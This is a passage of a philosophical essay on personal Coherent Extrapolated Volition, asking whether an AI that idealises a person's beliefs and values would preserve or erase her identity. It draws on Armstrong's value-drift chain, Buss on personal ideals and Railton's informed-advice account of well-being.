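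Most of these preferences would probably also survive extrapolation. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain them by anticipated regret: people expect to regret hearing bad news they can do nothing about, or spoiling a surprise. In support of this, people who preferred a sure gain to a gamble were also more likely to decline the answers, though only by about 4 percentage points. Neither motive involves a mistake. A football fan's extrapolated self would know the final score, but she would also know that the fan watches for the suspense, so she would want a friend who has seen the match not to tell the fan the score.

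Further thinking threatens this kind of ignorance more than further facts do. As the paper points out, there is a good economic case for wanting to know when your partner will die, because you could plan your savings and your time together. Someone who thought about this for a year might decide they want to know. The question about life after death is closer to the obscurantist's situation than the question about football, because the answer could change what a person wants from the rest of her life.

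### The patient who insists on 50%

A comment under *Extrapolating an Obscurantist's Volition* describes two people who treat not knowing as a matter of principle. One proudly maintains that nobody can know whether God exists, but makes every decision as an atheist would. The commenter says he wears his obscurantism "as attire". His principle never influenced his decisions, so extrapolation can't remove its influence.

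The other is a woman who acts on her principle that nobody can ever establish with reasonable certainty whether homoeopathic remedies work. She gets cancer and has to choose between a conventional treatment with a 10% chance of success and a homoeopathic one with a 0.1% chance, the same as her chance of recovering spontaneously. She thinks that giving homoeopathy any chance other than 50% would mean claiming to know whether it works, so she treats its chance as 50% and chooses it.

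She has picked the treatment that, by her own figures, is five times as likely to save her, so her choice doesn't show whether she would give up anything for her principle. We can only tell once extrapolation replaces her 50% with 0.1%. If all she wants is to live, she will then choose the conventional treatment. But the commenter suggests that she may also want always to decide *as if* the chance were 50%, and that this desire might outweigh her desire to live, since people have often died for their beliefs.

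A little arithmetic shows how strong it would have to be. Let survival be worth 1 to her and death 0, and let *c* be what it is worth to her to act on her conviction, whether or not she lives. The conventional treatment is then worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the homoeopathic treatment is worth 0.001 × 1 + *c*. She will stick with homoeopathy only if

0.001 + *c* > 0.1, or *c* > 0.099.

Acting on her conviction must be worth more to her than an extra 9.9 percentage points of survival. That is a lot, though martyrs have given up more for their convictions. If the conventional treatment worked 90% of the time, the threshold for *c* would rise to 0.899, and her conviction would have to matter to her nearly as much as her life. She might therefore keep to the same conviction when facing one disease and abandon it when facing another.

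Whether *c* is above zero depends on why she insists on 50%. Another commenter objected that believing nobody can establish whether homoeopathy works is not the same as giving it a 50% chance. The first commenter dismissed this as nitpicking, since the woman in the story treats them as the same. But the distinction matters here because extrapolation is supposed to correct errors of reasoning as well as fact.

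Suppose she insists on 50% because she wants to be honest about the limits of what people know. Her extrapolated self learns that trials can test remedies, and that being unsure between two outcomes doesn't make them equally likely. Being honest now means using the figure of 0.1%. She no longer values deciding as if it were 50%, so *c* is zero and she takes the conventional treatment. But suppose instead she wants, for its own sake, to be someone who never lets a statistic settle this question. That desire doesn't rest on any claim about homoeopathy, so no discovery about homoeopathy counts against it, and *c* may well stay above 0.099.

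Correcting someone's factual beliefs removes the support for any conviction that rests on them, but a conviction held as a final desire can survive. This rule is useful but has exceptions in both directions. Final desires can give way to argument, as in Arbital's example of a man who loses his desire for revenge after a long discussion. A desire may also outlive the belief that produced it. Someone who started going to church out of faith may lose her faith but keep going because she has come to love the singing. An AI would need to know what a conviction rests on now, which may differ from what it first rested on.

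Extrapolation keeps the patient's desire to be honest, which she shares with many people, but removes her insistence on 50%, which almost nobody shares. If people's oddities lie mostly in their beliefs and their final desires are fairly ordinary, correcting their beliefs will tend to make them more alike.

### When beliefs and desires don't come apart

In an online comment about CEV, Ricky Loynd (2007) argued that if you keep stripping the beliefs from a person's goals, you end up with only biological drives, which animals have too. Extrapolation requires an AI to separate a person's goals from their beliefs, but most goals depend on further beliefs. For example, a man might want a promotion because he expects his father to respect him for it, and he might want that respect because of what he believes about his father.

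Those drives aren't what we value in each other. Loynd pointed out that we grieve when someone dies even if an identical twin carries on the same genes. We miss the shared experiences, the hopes, and the beliefs, "whether correct or mistaken or indeterminate". An AI that replaces a person's beliefs with its own therefore discards what we value in her, unless someone can say exactly which beliefs it should replace.

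This overstates what extrapolation would do to most people. Extrapolation corrects false beliefs and supplies missing ones, but that doesn't require removing true ones. A father's love for his daughter involves believing that she exists, that she is his, and that she was afraid of the dark when she was four. These beliefs are true, so they would remain. Only someone who was wrong about nearly everything would be left with bare drives. A later commenter on LessWrong, who reposted Loynd's remarks with approval, called them "a half-good point". He was sure that some of his values didn't depend on his beliefs, but suspected that others did.

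Loynd's demand for a line between goals and beliefs is harder to answer. The example of Fred and his diamond shows that one can draw the line in an easy case, but as Loynd said, toy examples like this don't show that one can draw it in general.

The commenter who reposted him had in mind the hard case of the "time cube guy", whose notorious website claimed that every day is really four days happening at once. The commenter thought that probably not much of the man would remain without his false beliefs and delusions. He also thought the man's values were so tangled up with them that there was no principled way to separate the two, and no uniquely correct extrapolation.

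Suppose the man wants universities to teach the time cube. The AI removes his belief in the cube and has to work out why he wanted this. Perhaps he wanted students to learn the truth, professors to admit that they had been wrong about him, or the world to remember his name. While he believed in the cube, having universities teach it would have satisfied all of these desires, so he never had to ask himself which mattered most. Without that belief, the answer affects what he should want now. If he mainly wanted students to learn the truth, he should be glad that universities ignored him, but if he mainly wanted fame, he needs a new theory to be known for.

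Fred's case doesn't have this difficulty. He asks for box A because he wants the diamond, and he can state that wish without mentioning any false belief. But his hope of becoming a celestial being free of hatred, which had to survive the loss of the myth, slightly resembles the time cube case because it partly depends on a false belief for its meaning.

Someone replied that the commenter was using common sense to predict the output of a process he didn't even have the concepts to specify, and the commenter agreed that he should be much less certain. That is reasonable, since an AI with a detailed model of the man might find evidence that nobody else has, such as what he cared about before he thought of the cube or what he daydreamed about when he was tired of it. But if he never preferred truth to fame or fame to truth, no examination of his present mind will reveal a preference. The AI could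 still predict what he would come to want after hearing the bad news, but he hasn't formed that desire yet, and it might depend on who told him and how.

Another suggestion in the same exchange was that a friendly AI might spend most of its time on this sort of disentangling, and would have to begin with "Sit down and let's talk." This is attractive, partly because the man would help decide what he had wanted all along. But it is quite different from extrapolating him, because he would actually change.

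The commenter concluded that some minds may be too confused for anyone to extract values from them, and that such people are "not salvageable". This seems too bleak, even for the time cube man. He presumably also wanted food, company and freedom from pain, and an AI could help him with these without working out what he had wanted from the universities.

The commenter's summary was that how well CEV works for someone depends on how far her desires can be separated from her beliefs, and that most people are probably somewhere in the middle. Suppose the AI has concluded that nobody hears a nun's prayers. She nurses the sick because she believes God asks her to, but also because she can't bear to see people suffer and because the women she loves do the same work. Without the first reason, she will still want to nurse. Her desire to get up at night to pray may have no other reason behind it, and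 if so it will disappear. Judging by the experiments in which people put moral traits at the centre of the self, most of her friends would say she was still herself, because she was still kind. But she would have lost most of what distinguished her from any other kind nurse.

### Losing an ideal for the sake of consistency

A person can also lose part of herself in extrapolation because some of her commitments conflict with each other. Unlike the losses described so far, this can happen without a false belief or a missing fact.

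Yudkowsky wants the AI to act only on the coherent parts of a person's volition, so his proposal doesn't require an extrapolated self to become perfectly consistent. But if one of her commitments conflicts with her other commitments, the extrapolated self could still give it up after thinking about the conflict for a long time. If she kept it, the AI could ignore it because it doesn't belong to a coherent part of her volition.

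In *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency* (2022), Sarah Buss, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, gives reasons to regard this as a real loss. She is writing about human beings, not AI. She starts from the fact that each of us is committed to being good enough in many different ways, for instance as a daughter, friend, teacher and citizen. Ideals like these make some things look required and not just desirable. A woman who wants to be a good enough daughter thinks she has to do something about her mother's illness, and doesn't see it merely as one consideration among others.

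Buss accepts that coherence is good, other things being equal. Each of us has only one life to fit our ideals into, so if two aims are incompatible, we seem to have a reason to revise one of them. We can also revise an ideal without losing it. She borrows an example from Carl Elliott, who observes that for centuries in China, a mother who wanted to be a good parent would bind her daughter's feet. As society changed, foot-binding became very bad advice for such a mother. An extrapolation that turned her against it could leave her just as devoted to being a good parent.

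But an ideal must exclude some actions. There may be endless ways of sitting on a chair, Buss says, but some postures still don't count as sitting. In her most vivid example, a woman can save a small child's life only by being horrible to him. She has to tell him that he is stupid and disgusting, lock him in a small dark room, and ignore him when he begs for help. Buss agrees that she should do it, but says she shouldn't conclude that it was kind. If kindness could include this, it would exclude nothing, and there would be no point in being committed to it. On Buss's view, the woman did what she had most reason to do but also violated a real requirement, so it makes sense for her to feel guilty.

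Someone could avoid such conflicts by giving up or reinterpreting an ideal whenever it got in the way of her overall judgement. Buss thinks that this would leave her with "a pitifully attenuated identity". She would stand for nothing except doing whatever the reasons favored on each occasion, and she would have nothing else to betray. Buss cites other philosophers who have had similar thoughts, including Elijah Millgram, who says that making a person's preferences perfectly consistent could amount to "deleting core components of one's personality".

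In personal CEV, resolving the conflicts that interest Buss could change who a person is, whereas Arbital's pizza eater could lose her circular preferences and still be herself. These conflicts don't always leave an AI unsure what to do. The woman who saves the child may have no doubt that saving him comes first, and an extrapolated self with tidier ideals would make the same choice. But afterwards the real woman would want to ask the child's forgiveness and spend years making it up to him. The extrapolated self has decided that she did nothing unkind, so an AI that followed its wishes would treat amends as unnecessary.

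The homoeopathy calculation has a similar limitation. It treats the patient's conviction as one good among others, with a value of *c*, which she trades against her chance of living. If her conviction is an ideal in Buss's sense, she doesn't see it that way. She might take the conventional treatment because she wants to live, and feel for the rest of her life that she had betrayed herself. The AI would calculate that *c* had been less than 0.099, which fits her choice but leaves out her sense of betrayal.

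Buss admits that her argument isn't decisive. A referee asked her whether a commitment might be perfectly genuine and yet have "unlimited plasticity", so that its owner could always adjust it to avoid a conflict. She doesn't claim to have refuted people who think so, but she thinks they have to show that people could live like that and that it would be a good way to live. Personal CEV would still be in trouble if even some of the people it is applied to held their ideals in the way Buss describes. A defender of extrapolation can tell the time cube man that he has lost only his mistakes, but can't say the same to a woman who has given up being a good enough daughter because it clashed with being a good enough doctor, since neither ideal was a mistake.

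## How far can extrapolation go before the result is someone else?

A woman who gives up one ideal because it conflicts with another has lost one thing that her friends could name. But extrapolation may go on for much longer. Yudkowsky imagines it covering fifty years of growing up, and earlier changes would already have altered the person deciding what to change next. Small losses could add up to a large one without the person objecting at any stage.

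### Seven versions of one man

In *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes how extrapolation might turn him into someone else. He starts as Armstrong 1, who would like to be more altruistic towards other people. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and begins to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should count for more than animals, so he decides to care equally about all sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 notices that sentience has no clear boundary and extends his concern to everything alive. Armstrong 5 finds that life has no clear boundary either, since viruses are hard to classify, and decides to value all worthwhile things, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 reasons that anything might be beautiful to the right observer, so he makes himself value everything.

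Armstrong 7 now sees animals eating each other and damaging valuable rocks. He concludes that the most moral thing he can do is destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world where nothing ever changes.

Armstrong says only that something like this is possible. He argues that you might trust the person you want to be to do the right things, but you "can't trust them to want to be the right person". He would therefore want his initial values to take priority in any large conflict.

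Armstrong also denies that Armstrong 7's values deserve any credit for having grown out of his own. Torturers could probably bring him to accept any values, and those would have grown out of his own too. He expects the objection that torture works against its victim's wishes, while the chain follows them at every step. He replies that, now that he knows where the path leads, he wants to take a different one. He would give up one of three ambitions that appeal to him to avoid becoming Armstrong 7, but he isn't sure whether to stop trying to be more altruistic, leave his own motives alone, or learn less.

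### Why approval doesn't add up

Each version of Armstrong approves of the next, but the first may not approve of the last, because each one judges by the values he has at the time. Armstrong 6 decides that rocks matter, and Armstrong 1 never gets to judge that decision.

The title of the post alludes to "Murder-Gandhi", a character in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, a 2012 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Gandhi refuses a pill that would turn him into a murderer, even for a million dollars. He is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. Suppose that Gandhi, at any stage, is comfortable with becoming at most 5% more murderous than he is at that point. The original Gandhi plans to stop after five pills. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth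 has already changed by 5%, and he is comfortable with changing by another 5%. He keeps taking pills for the same reason until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

Armstrong's successive selves think they are improving, so they have less reason to be wary than Gandhi, who knows he is giving something up for the money.

Small losses at each step can add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each step preserves 90% of the distinctive attitudes a person still has. After *n* steps, the share left is 0.9ⁿ. The six steps from Armstrong 1 to Armstrong 7 would leave 53%, a seventh would leave 48%, and twenty would leave 12%. Psychological continuity never breaks, because each self shares 90% of these attitudes with the one before, but the direct connections between the first self and the last steadily disappear. Smaller steps only delay this. If each step preserved 99%, the share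 would fall below half at the sixty-ninth step.

This calculation assumes that every attitude is equally at risk at every step, which is probably false of real people. Suppose instead that 70% of someone's distinctive attitudes are secure, meaning that no learning or reflection would change them, and that each step removes a tenth of what is left of the other 30%. She then keeps 86% of her distinctive attitudes after six steps and 74% after twenty, and she never falls below 70%. The number of steps matters much less if some attitudes are secure. In Armstrong's story none are, and he eventually loses even his preference for living people over rocks.

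In a comment under the post, Armstrong suggested another way to tell whether an extrapolation has gone too far, which is to count the different endings it can reach. If ten trillion moral starting points led to only a thousand endings, an average of ten billion starting points would lead to each one, and Armstrong thought this would show a flaw in the process. Another commenter disagreed, since there may be far fewer satisfactory endings than starting points. That could well be true, but even if all thousand endings were satisfactory, an ending that ten billion different people would reach could contain very little that was particular to any of them.

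### Which step should the AI refuse?

Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong with an imaginary scene in which he shows Armstrong's chain to a young AI as an example of how CEV shouldn't work. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it. In another commenter's continuation, the programmer says he isn't smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI then asks him for a rule about which upgrades are safe.

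The other commenters disagreed about which step to forbid. One chose the first, because "more altruism" is something people feel they ought to say but is too vague to preserve what they value. People can become more altruistic in many different directions. Another commenter pointed out that most of the steps widen the class of things to care about, rather than increasing how much to care, and do so without regard to the reason for caring. If we should care about others because they can feel pleasure and pain, then plants, viruses and rocks never qualify. A third noted that things on either side of a blurred boundary can still differ, so Armstrong 4 could have weighted creatures by how sentient they are.

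These are good criticisms of the chain, but they do little to protect personal CEV. The formula depends on what she would want if she were more the person she wished she were, which is at least as vague as what she would want if she were more altruistic. If vagueness is enough to rule out the first step, it would also rule out most people's wishes to improve themselves. Armstrong also meant his seven steps only as an illustration, and told one critic to substitute a different example of drifting values if this one didn't work for him. Finding the bad step in one chain doesn't guarantee that an AI would find it in every other.

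Another commenter replied that a competent procedure would avoid the bad step by itself. Extrapolation is supposed to make people think better, so each Armstrong should be better than the last at spotting mistakes. Armstrong 5 decides to value all worthwhile things, which amounts to valuing whatever is valuable. The commenter doubted that even Armstrong 1 would fall for that.

More intelligence may not prevent every bad step, because some may involve no mistake in reasoning. Suppose that a mother, after long reflection and without any such mistake, comes to care about strangers exactly as much as about her own children. Becoming more intelligent after that would make her better at serving everyone equally, but it would give her no particular reason to go back. Her earlier self might find this appalling, and checking her arguments for errors would not explain why.

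The same commenter suggested that Armstrong 1 should have to approve every step. Armstrong 2 could argue his case, and if he succeeded, the procedure would go on to Armstrong 3. This would be an improvement if Armstrong 1 remained the judge throughout, because his approval would then cover the whole chain. But it would give a veto to someone who may be badly mistaken.

Another reader of the post pictured a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses to give black people rights because the argument for doing so would also lead to rights for women. His horror at the conclusion comes from his false beliefs, so it shouldn't count against the argument. On this view, Armstrong 1 has no say in the result until he has gone through all the reasoning. In a similar example, Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks interracial marriage would disgust even most of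 the abolitionists, and some might wonder whether abolishing slavery had been a good idea if this was where it led. He expects something about the far future to horrify us too, however good that future is.

Horror is therefore poor evidence that an extrapolation has gone wrong. But if Armstrong 1 has to go through all the reasoning first, he may be Armstrong 7 by the time he votes. The historical example also leaves out the problem of identity. The Americans of 2000 were different people from the Americans of 1800 and didn't need to be the same, so the change could be a great moral improvement even though no individual lived through it. In personal CEV, the better values must also be the person's own, which doesn't follow from their being better.

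Another commenter offered a closer comparison with children who foresee that they will grow up to care more about work and less about play. The children might see this as a problem and try to prevent it, though most adults are glad that nobody helped them do so. This suggests that losing most of one's early attitudes is not always a disaster. But children usually hope to grow up, even if they misunderstand what it involves, and they have had little time to form commitments that adulthood could destroy. It is harder to tell a woman of fifty that she should view the loss of her lifelong convictions the same way.

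### Fred goes to school

The same worry arises about Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer Fred, who would need years of study before he could write the code for a benevolent AI. Today's Fred might not recognise the resulting programmer as himself.

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), AI researcher Ben Goertzel discusses a hypothetical person named Fred and writes that it isn't clear that the current Fred would consider "all or any" of the future Freds the same person as himself.

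Fred would presumably recognise an extrapolated Fred who remembered his childhood and knew his mother's name, but he might not recognise that man's interests. Still, at least one of his wishes, that nobody should turn the solar system into paperclips, would survive the extrapolation. A long extrapolation does little harm when it arrives at something the person already wanted. It is more worrying when the extrapolated Fred wants something that today's Fred has no inkling of, such as a rule about which kinds of computer program deserve rights.

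*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a LessWrong post by XiXiDu, argues that there is no set of values that a person "really" wants, because values depend on circumstances and extrapolation changes those circumstances. The post contrasts a forager who wants to hunt well and become chief of his tribe with a computer scientist who studies Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The computer scientist wants to know whether a very large random board could end up with every cell off. The forager might have been a vegetarian mathematician in other circumstances, but by the post's argument, this doesn't mean that he really wants to solve abstract problems and just doesn't know it.

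The post also argues that knowledge meant to help someone achieve a goal can end up replacing that goal. The forager learns to reason better because he wants to feed his tribe, and ends up wanting to eliminate poverty in a distant country. XiXiDu asks how much of the original values is then left. Similarly, someone who used to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, might learn game theory and betray his partner for the bigger payoff. A commenter replied that such a person has confused himself. If he had cooperated because he didn't want to take advantage of someone, nothing in game theory gave him a reason to stop. That seems right, but an AI would then have to distinguish learning that enlightened someone from learning that merely led him to abandon what he cared about.

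Two other replies to *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* are meant to show that the forager loses less than he seems to. The first is that the computer scientist has to say what the forager should want, not what he himself wants, much as you might recommend a film you don't want to see again. Railton's informed adviser, A+, has the same job. The computer scientist could be bored by hunting and still tell the forager where to find the herd. But this works only while the forager's aims are fixed. If the adviser has to say whether hunting should matter to the forager at all, his own loss of interest may affect the answer.

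The other reply is that both men's goals are means to something more basic. Nobody wants to know about the Conway board for its own sake. The computer scientist enjoys a puzzle or hopes for status, and the forager who wants to be chief hopes for status too. This makes them look more alike, but only by describing them in terms that fit almost everyone. The forager was the man he was because he knew every path through the valley and meant to lead his people along them, not because he loved status.

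### Where should it stop?

Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to set a limit before he takes any pills. He could swear to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The limit is arbitrary, but Gandhi still has all his original values when he chooses it, as the Russian nobleman did when he asked his wife to hold him to a promise.

A comment on *Mahatma Armstrong* proposed two ways to build such a limit into CEV. The first was for the AI to look ahead and not take the first step if its eventual consequences would be unacceptable to the person as she is now. The commenter thought this safe but not ideal, because a committed racist would then never accept a version of his values without the racism. The second was to extrapolate people by no more than two or three steps and let the extrapolated self raise or lower that number. But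 a self who can raise the number is in the same position as the 95% Gandhi, who would like a new limit at 90%. Two or three steps could also change someone in almost any way if the steps were big enough.

It would be safer to measure how far she has come from where she started. Goertzel's experiments with a probabilistic reasoning program give some evidence for this. He gave the program an inconsistent set of beliefs and had it repeatedly replace one belief with another that fitted better with the rest. Sometimes the result was very different from the original set, even though a consistent set existed quite close to the original. A person who makes her convictions consistent one by one might likewise end up much farther from her original convictions than she needed to.

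Goertzel's alternative to CEV drops the extrapolation. It looks for a compact, consistent set of goals and beliefs that is well supported by evidence and as similar as possible to those people now hold. He designed it for whole populations, but for one person it would mean finding the nearest consistent version of what she already wants and believes. He admits that it would probably preserve more of the bad in people than CEV would.

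Yudkowsky measures his grades of distance from the person's actual decision. He says extrapolation has to start from "the foothills of your current self", beginning with the person's present idea of wisdom and tracking the growing distance as that idea changes.

But these grades mostly measure how hard a wish is to explain, not how much of her it leaves behind. Armstrong 1 can understand what Armstrong 7 wants in about a minute, so although he finds it appalling, it isn't at long distance in that sense. Yudkowsky also counts shaky steps as adding distance, which would help in this case because some of Armstrong's arguments are bad. But even if every step were firm, the extrapolation could arrive at values that she now understands perfectly well and detests. Her detesting them, not any difficulty in understanding them, would then be the sign that something was wrong.

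Yudkowsky says people should extrapolate a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that. He says people are too unreliable at extrapolating one another's wishes and too ready to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He allows exceptions, such as parents with their children, and thinks an AI needs different precautions.

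Whether the extrapolated person is still Fred doesn't depend on how reliable the extrapolator is or how little it meddles, though an AI might well do better than a friend on both counts. Greater reliability could even make the problem worse. A friend trying to guess what Fred would want after fifty years of study would soon go wrong, whereas an AI might correctly predict the wishes of someone who had nothing in common with Fred.

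Yudkowsky's original rules for the AI let distant selves warn more easily than they could command, as in his cheesecake example. He adds that a warning needs less support, and can come from more distant selves, when it rules out a narrower range of futures. Armstrong 7 wants a very particular future, a lifeless one in which nothing moves, so these rules would give his wish hardly any force. Calling the wish a warning against life wouldn't help him either, since that warning would rule out almost every future.

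The rule gives less protection to someone like the nun who gets up at night to pray. Suppose her distant self regrets those hours and says she should stop. This warning forbids one small practice and leaves the rest of her life open, so it should pass easily. The habits and loyalties that set people apart are often this narrow, so a distant self who couldn't command the nun to become a different person might get the same result by warning her against one thing at a time.

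Yudkowsky made these rules optional because he worried that people might find it too hard to agree on large improvements to whatever the programmers first built, and because such rules are easier to add later than to remove. The first reason is weaker for personal CEV, since one person doesn't need anyone else's agreement. The second still applies, because a self who had learned enough to see that the limit was a mistake might be too far from the present person to be allowed to remove it. But if the limit is optional, the extrapolated self it was meant to restrain gets to decide whether to have it.

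Yudkowsky later suggested a rule for humanity that resembles a compromise. The AI would extrapolate far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree, as long as those wishes didn't conflict with long-distance vetoes. He could imagine handing over to a will that nobody can understand, but only for a reason that he could understand, since "otherwise it is hard for me to remember why I care."

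If the AI could extrapolate only a short distance, it would have to count murdering Steve as what Fred wants. But a medium limit also has problems. In Goertzel's variation on the story, Fred plans to marry Susie. The AI looks into his mind and discovers that he is drawn to her because she reminds him of his mother, and that a Fred without this attraction would be disgusted by the marriage. The AI would then exclude the marriage from Fred's volition by the same reasoning that excluded the murder. Goertzel thinks most people would be very wary of an AI that told them this was what they really wanted.

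The further an AI extrapolates a person's wishes, the more of her mistakes it corrects, but the less of her may remain. No single limit prevents both uncorrected mistakes and loss of identity for everyone. The limit can vary from wish to wish, though. An AI could extrapolate a long way on whether a medicine works and hardly at all on whom to marry. But for the patient who insists on treating homoeopathy's chances as 50%, it would first have to decide whether this was an opinion about medicine or one of the things she lives for.

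## Are the wishes of an idealised self still the person's own?

The simplest defence of personal CEV against the charge of erasure is that it changes a model of the person and leaves the person as she is. An AI could work out what the homoeopathy patient would want if she lacked her conviction, without telling her, and she would keep her belief. The obscurantist likewise keeps her life and her character, because all the learning takes place in the model and she never opens the encyclopedia.

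The defence is sound, but it doesn't show that the AI is acting on her wishes. If the modelled person has changed enough, that person's wishes may have no more authority over her than a well-read stranger's. Philosophers faced this problem well before anyone proposed CEV. Their solution was to ask what the informed person would advise her actual self to do, rather than what she would want for herself.

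### From informed wishes to informed advice

Suppose a woman wants to see a film tonight but doesn't know when it starts. Looking up the time would be good for her. But a fully informed version of her would already know the time and have no desire to look it up, so if her good is whatever she would want with full information, looking it up isn't good for her. Muehlhauser and Williamson use this example to explain why several philosophers came to define a person's good by what her informed self would advise, rather than by what that self would want for herself. The informed woman can see that her uninformed self needs a film listing, even though she doesn't need one herself.

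Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named the underlying mistake and found it in theories of knowledge as well as in Rawls's definition of "good". A theory commits the conditional fallacy when it defines something by what would happen under certain conditions, although those conditions would change that thing, just as shaking a man to ask whether he is asleep would wake him.

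This mistake is especially likely with wishes not to know something. Murphy (1999) quotes a test from the philosopher Richard Brandt, who in 1979 called a desire irrational if it can't survive clear and repeated judgements about established facts. A football fan who has recorded a match may not want to hear the score. Applying the test would mean telling her the score several times, after which her wish would have no purpose. It may well disappear, but that wouldn't show that there was ever anything wrong with it.

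Railton's formula avoids the mistake. It asks A+, who has full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances. The difference between the two views is easy to miss:

- Informed wishes: X is good for A if A+ wants X.
- Informed advice: X is good for A if A+ would want A to want X, were A+ in A's place.

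On the second view, the obscurantist may get to keep her ignorance. Her informed self has read every book she refuses to read, and may have enjoyed them all. But the informed self also knows how much the real woman loves some mystery in the world, and how miserable she would be if she started reading. The informed self may therefore want the AI to leave the real woman alone.

This saves more than the model defence did, since the AI now has a positive reason to protect the obscurantist's character. But the advice still rests on knowledge that she rejects. The advisor has read the books, compared the two lives and concluded that ignorance suits her. If the books had contained something useful enough, the advisor would have told her to read them. She didn't want her ignorance to depend on a review of what she was missing.

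### Getting from the advisor's desires to hers

An informed self can also misinterpret a wish. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, describes an example from a class discussion. A's strongest desire is that his mind should never decline, and he would rather die than have it decline. Many people have a milder version of this wish when they think about Alzheimer's disease. Railton's idealisation corrects only A's information and choice of means, so A's idealised self, A+, could keep the desire. But A+ is far cleverer than A, so ending up in A's condition would be a terrible decline for him, and he would want to die. Railton's formula then implies that death is good for A, even though A hasn't declined.

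The problem arises when a wish refers to the condition of whoever holds it, because what the wish is about then changes with the holder. The post credits Liz Harman with two repairs. A+, the idealised A, could keep the wish with its original content, so that he wants to be no stupider than A actually is. Or he could say what he wants on the supposition that he is, and always has been, A. He would then draw on everything he knows, but without counting himself as knowing it. For example, he might think that logic is a fine subject and that, supposing he had never studied it, he ought to take a course.

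The obscurantist may have a wish of this kind, such as "I don't want to know more than I do now." If her informed self adopts those words unchanged, they refer to the informed self's own enormous knowledge, and they give the informed self no reason to object if the real woman learns just as much. With either repair, the wish refers to what the real woman knows, and teaching her anything goes against it. So how a programmer interprets the word "now" could decide whether the AI tries to educate her.

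Even when the advisor understands the wish correctly, she needs some way to get from her own desires to the ones that suit the actual person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that Railton doesn't provide one. John may want his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, but this desire reflects John's goals and isn't evidence of what is good for the neighbor. Likewise, an informed self who wants leisure for herself and hard labor for her actual self may have a perverse wish to see that self suffer. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence aims at someone's well-being, which is what Railton was trying to explain.

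Some circularity is acceptable in an AI that only estimates a person's values, but its programmers still have to specify what the advisor should aim at. Shemmer's own requirement is more useful to them. The advisor should give only advice that she could in principle justify to the actual person, or to someone that person has good reason to trust. Any other advice is imposed on the person. For example, suppose a man's informed self converts to a religion that his information permits but does not require him to adopt. The convert would like the actual man to convert too, but the actual man has no reason to.

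A warning that the glass contains petrol and not gin would meet this requirement, because the drinker wants to live. A recommendation to try vanilla ice cream might not meet it if the person has eaten only chocolate and none of his existing aims favors vanilla. His informed self could tell him that it prefers vanilla, but couldn't give him a reason to share that preference. Shemmer thinks this result conflicts with what most of us believe about well-being, since vanilla might be good for him. You could reply that he wants pleasure and vanilla would give him some. Shemmer answers that anyone who uses desires to explain pleasure and well-being can't take pleasure for granted. But an AI isn't offering a theory of well-being, so it can notice that he likes sweet things and offer him some vanilla.

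The requirement would also give the obscurantist some protection, but how much depends on whom she could reasonably trust. If only people who have read the forbidden books can follow the justification, she may think the books have already corrupted those people.

### Railton's ban on alien goods

Railton insisted that what is valuable in itself for a person must have some connection with what she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. Denying this, he thought, would produce "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo writes in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* that many philosophers agree Railton's claim expresses something true, but there is little consensus about how to understand it.

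Railton's ban rules out a good that fails to attract a person even when she is aware, but it allows one that attracts her only after she has become aware. This matters because the obscurantist's whole complaint is about what becoming aware does to her attitudes.

Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of full-information theories to two powerful intuitions. Roughly, a person's good should be able to motivate her, and someone who knows more should be better placed to tell what it is. Loeb argues that no single theory can adequately account for both. Fred's case easily satisfies the two intuitions, because knowing where the diamond is makes him want the right box. The obscurantist's informed self is better placed to compare the two lives, but the life it recommends may disgust her instead of motivating her.

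A defender of personal CEV could give up the intuition about motivation, on the grounds that an AI uses CEV to find out what a person values, not to define it. But if the AI's conclusions about her values leave the person completely indifferent, even after a patient explanation, that is some evidence that those conclusions are wrong.

One could also apply the ban by asking where a new desire came from. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* questions what A+ is for if he has to keep all of A's ultimate ends. A commenter replied that a flood of information might change those ends, and the author reported that Railton had said much the same. The author then imagined that learning all the facts about snails would, for no intelligible reason, make people want to count blades of grass, and argued that this desire would have no authority over us because it would come from a quirk of our psychology.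 The commenter thought fully informed people would know how oddly the desire had arisen and would probably have other desires that opposed it.

The author also quoted Railton's remark about a fool who has no wish to lead a reflective life. Learning about the life of Socrates could attract him to such a life only if he already had some positive feeling for the information to draw on. An AI could test each new desire by checking whether it traces back to something in the actual person. A desire to count grass would fail, but a love of books would probably pass, even in the obscurantist, since nearly everyone has some curiosity. A desire can pass this test and still displace what she values most.

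Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, interprets the ban as a limit on the goods a person already has. In one example, Samia writes for a newspaper. Writing gives her no pleasure and leaves her depressed, and she sees no value in it apart from the pay. It is very hard to believe that writing is good for her in itself. Hawkins concludes that something can be good in itself for a person at a given time only if she responds to it positively, or would if she were aware of it. So if the AI stocks the village library and the obscurantist goes on hating it, the library isn't a good in her life, whatever her informed self thinks of it.

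But Hawkins doesn't apply this limit to goods that a person could have later. To get them, the person may have to change parts of herself, and the best choice for her may be one that she "does not recognize as good at all". Hawkins's version of the ban protects the obscurantist only from goods she can't enjoy, so an AI could obey it by turning her into someone who loves the library.

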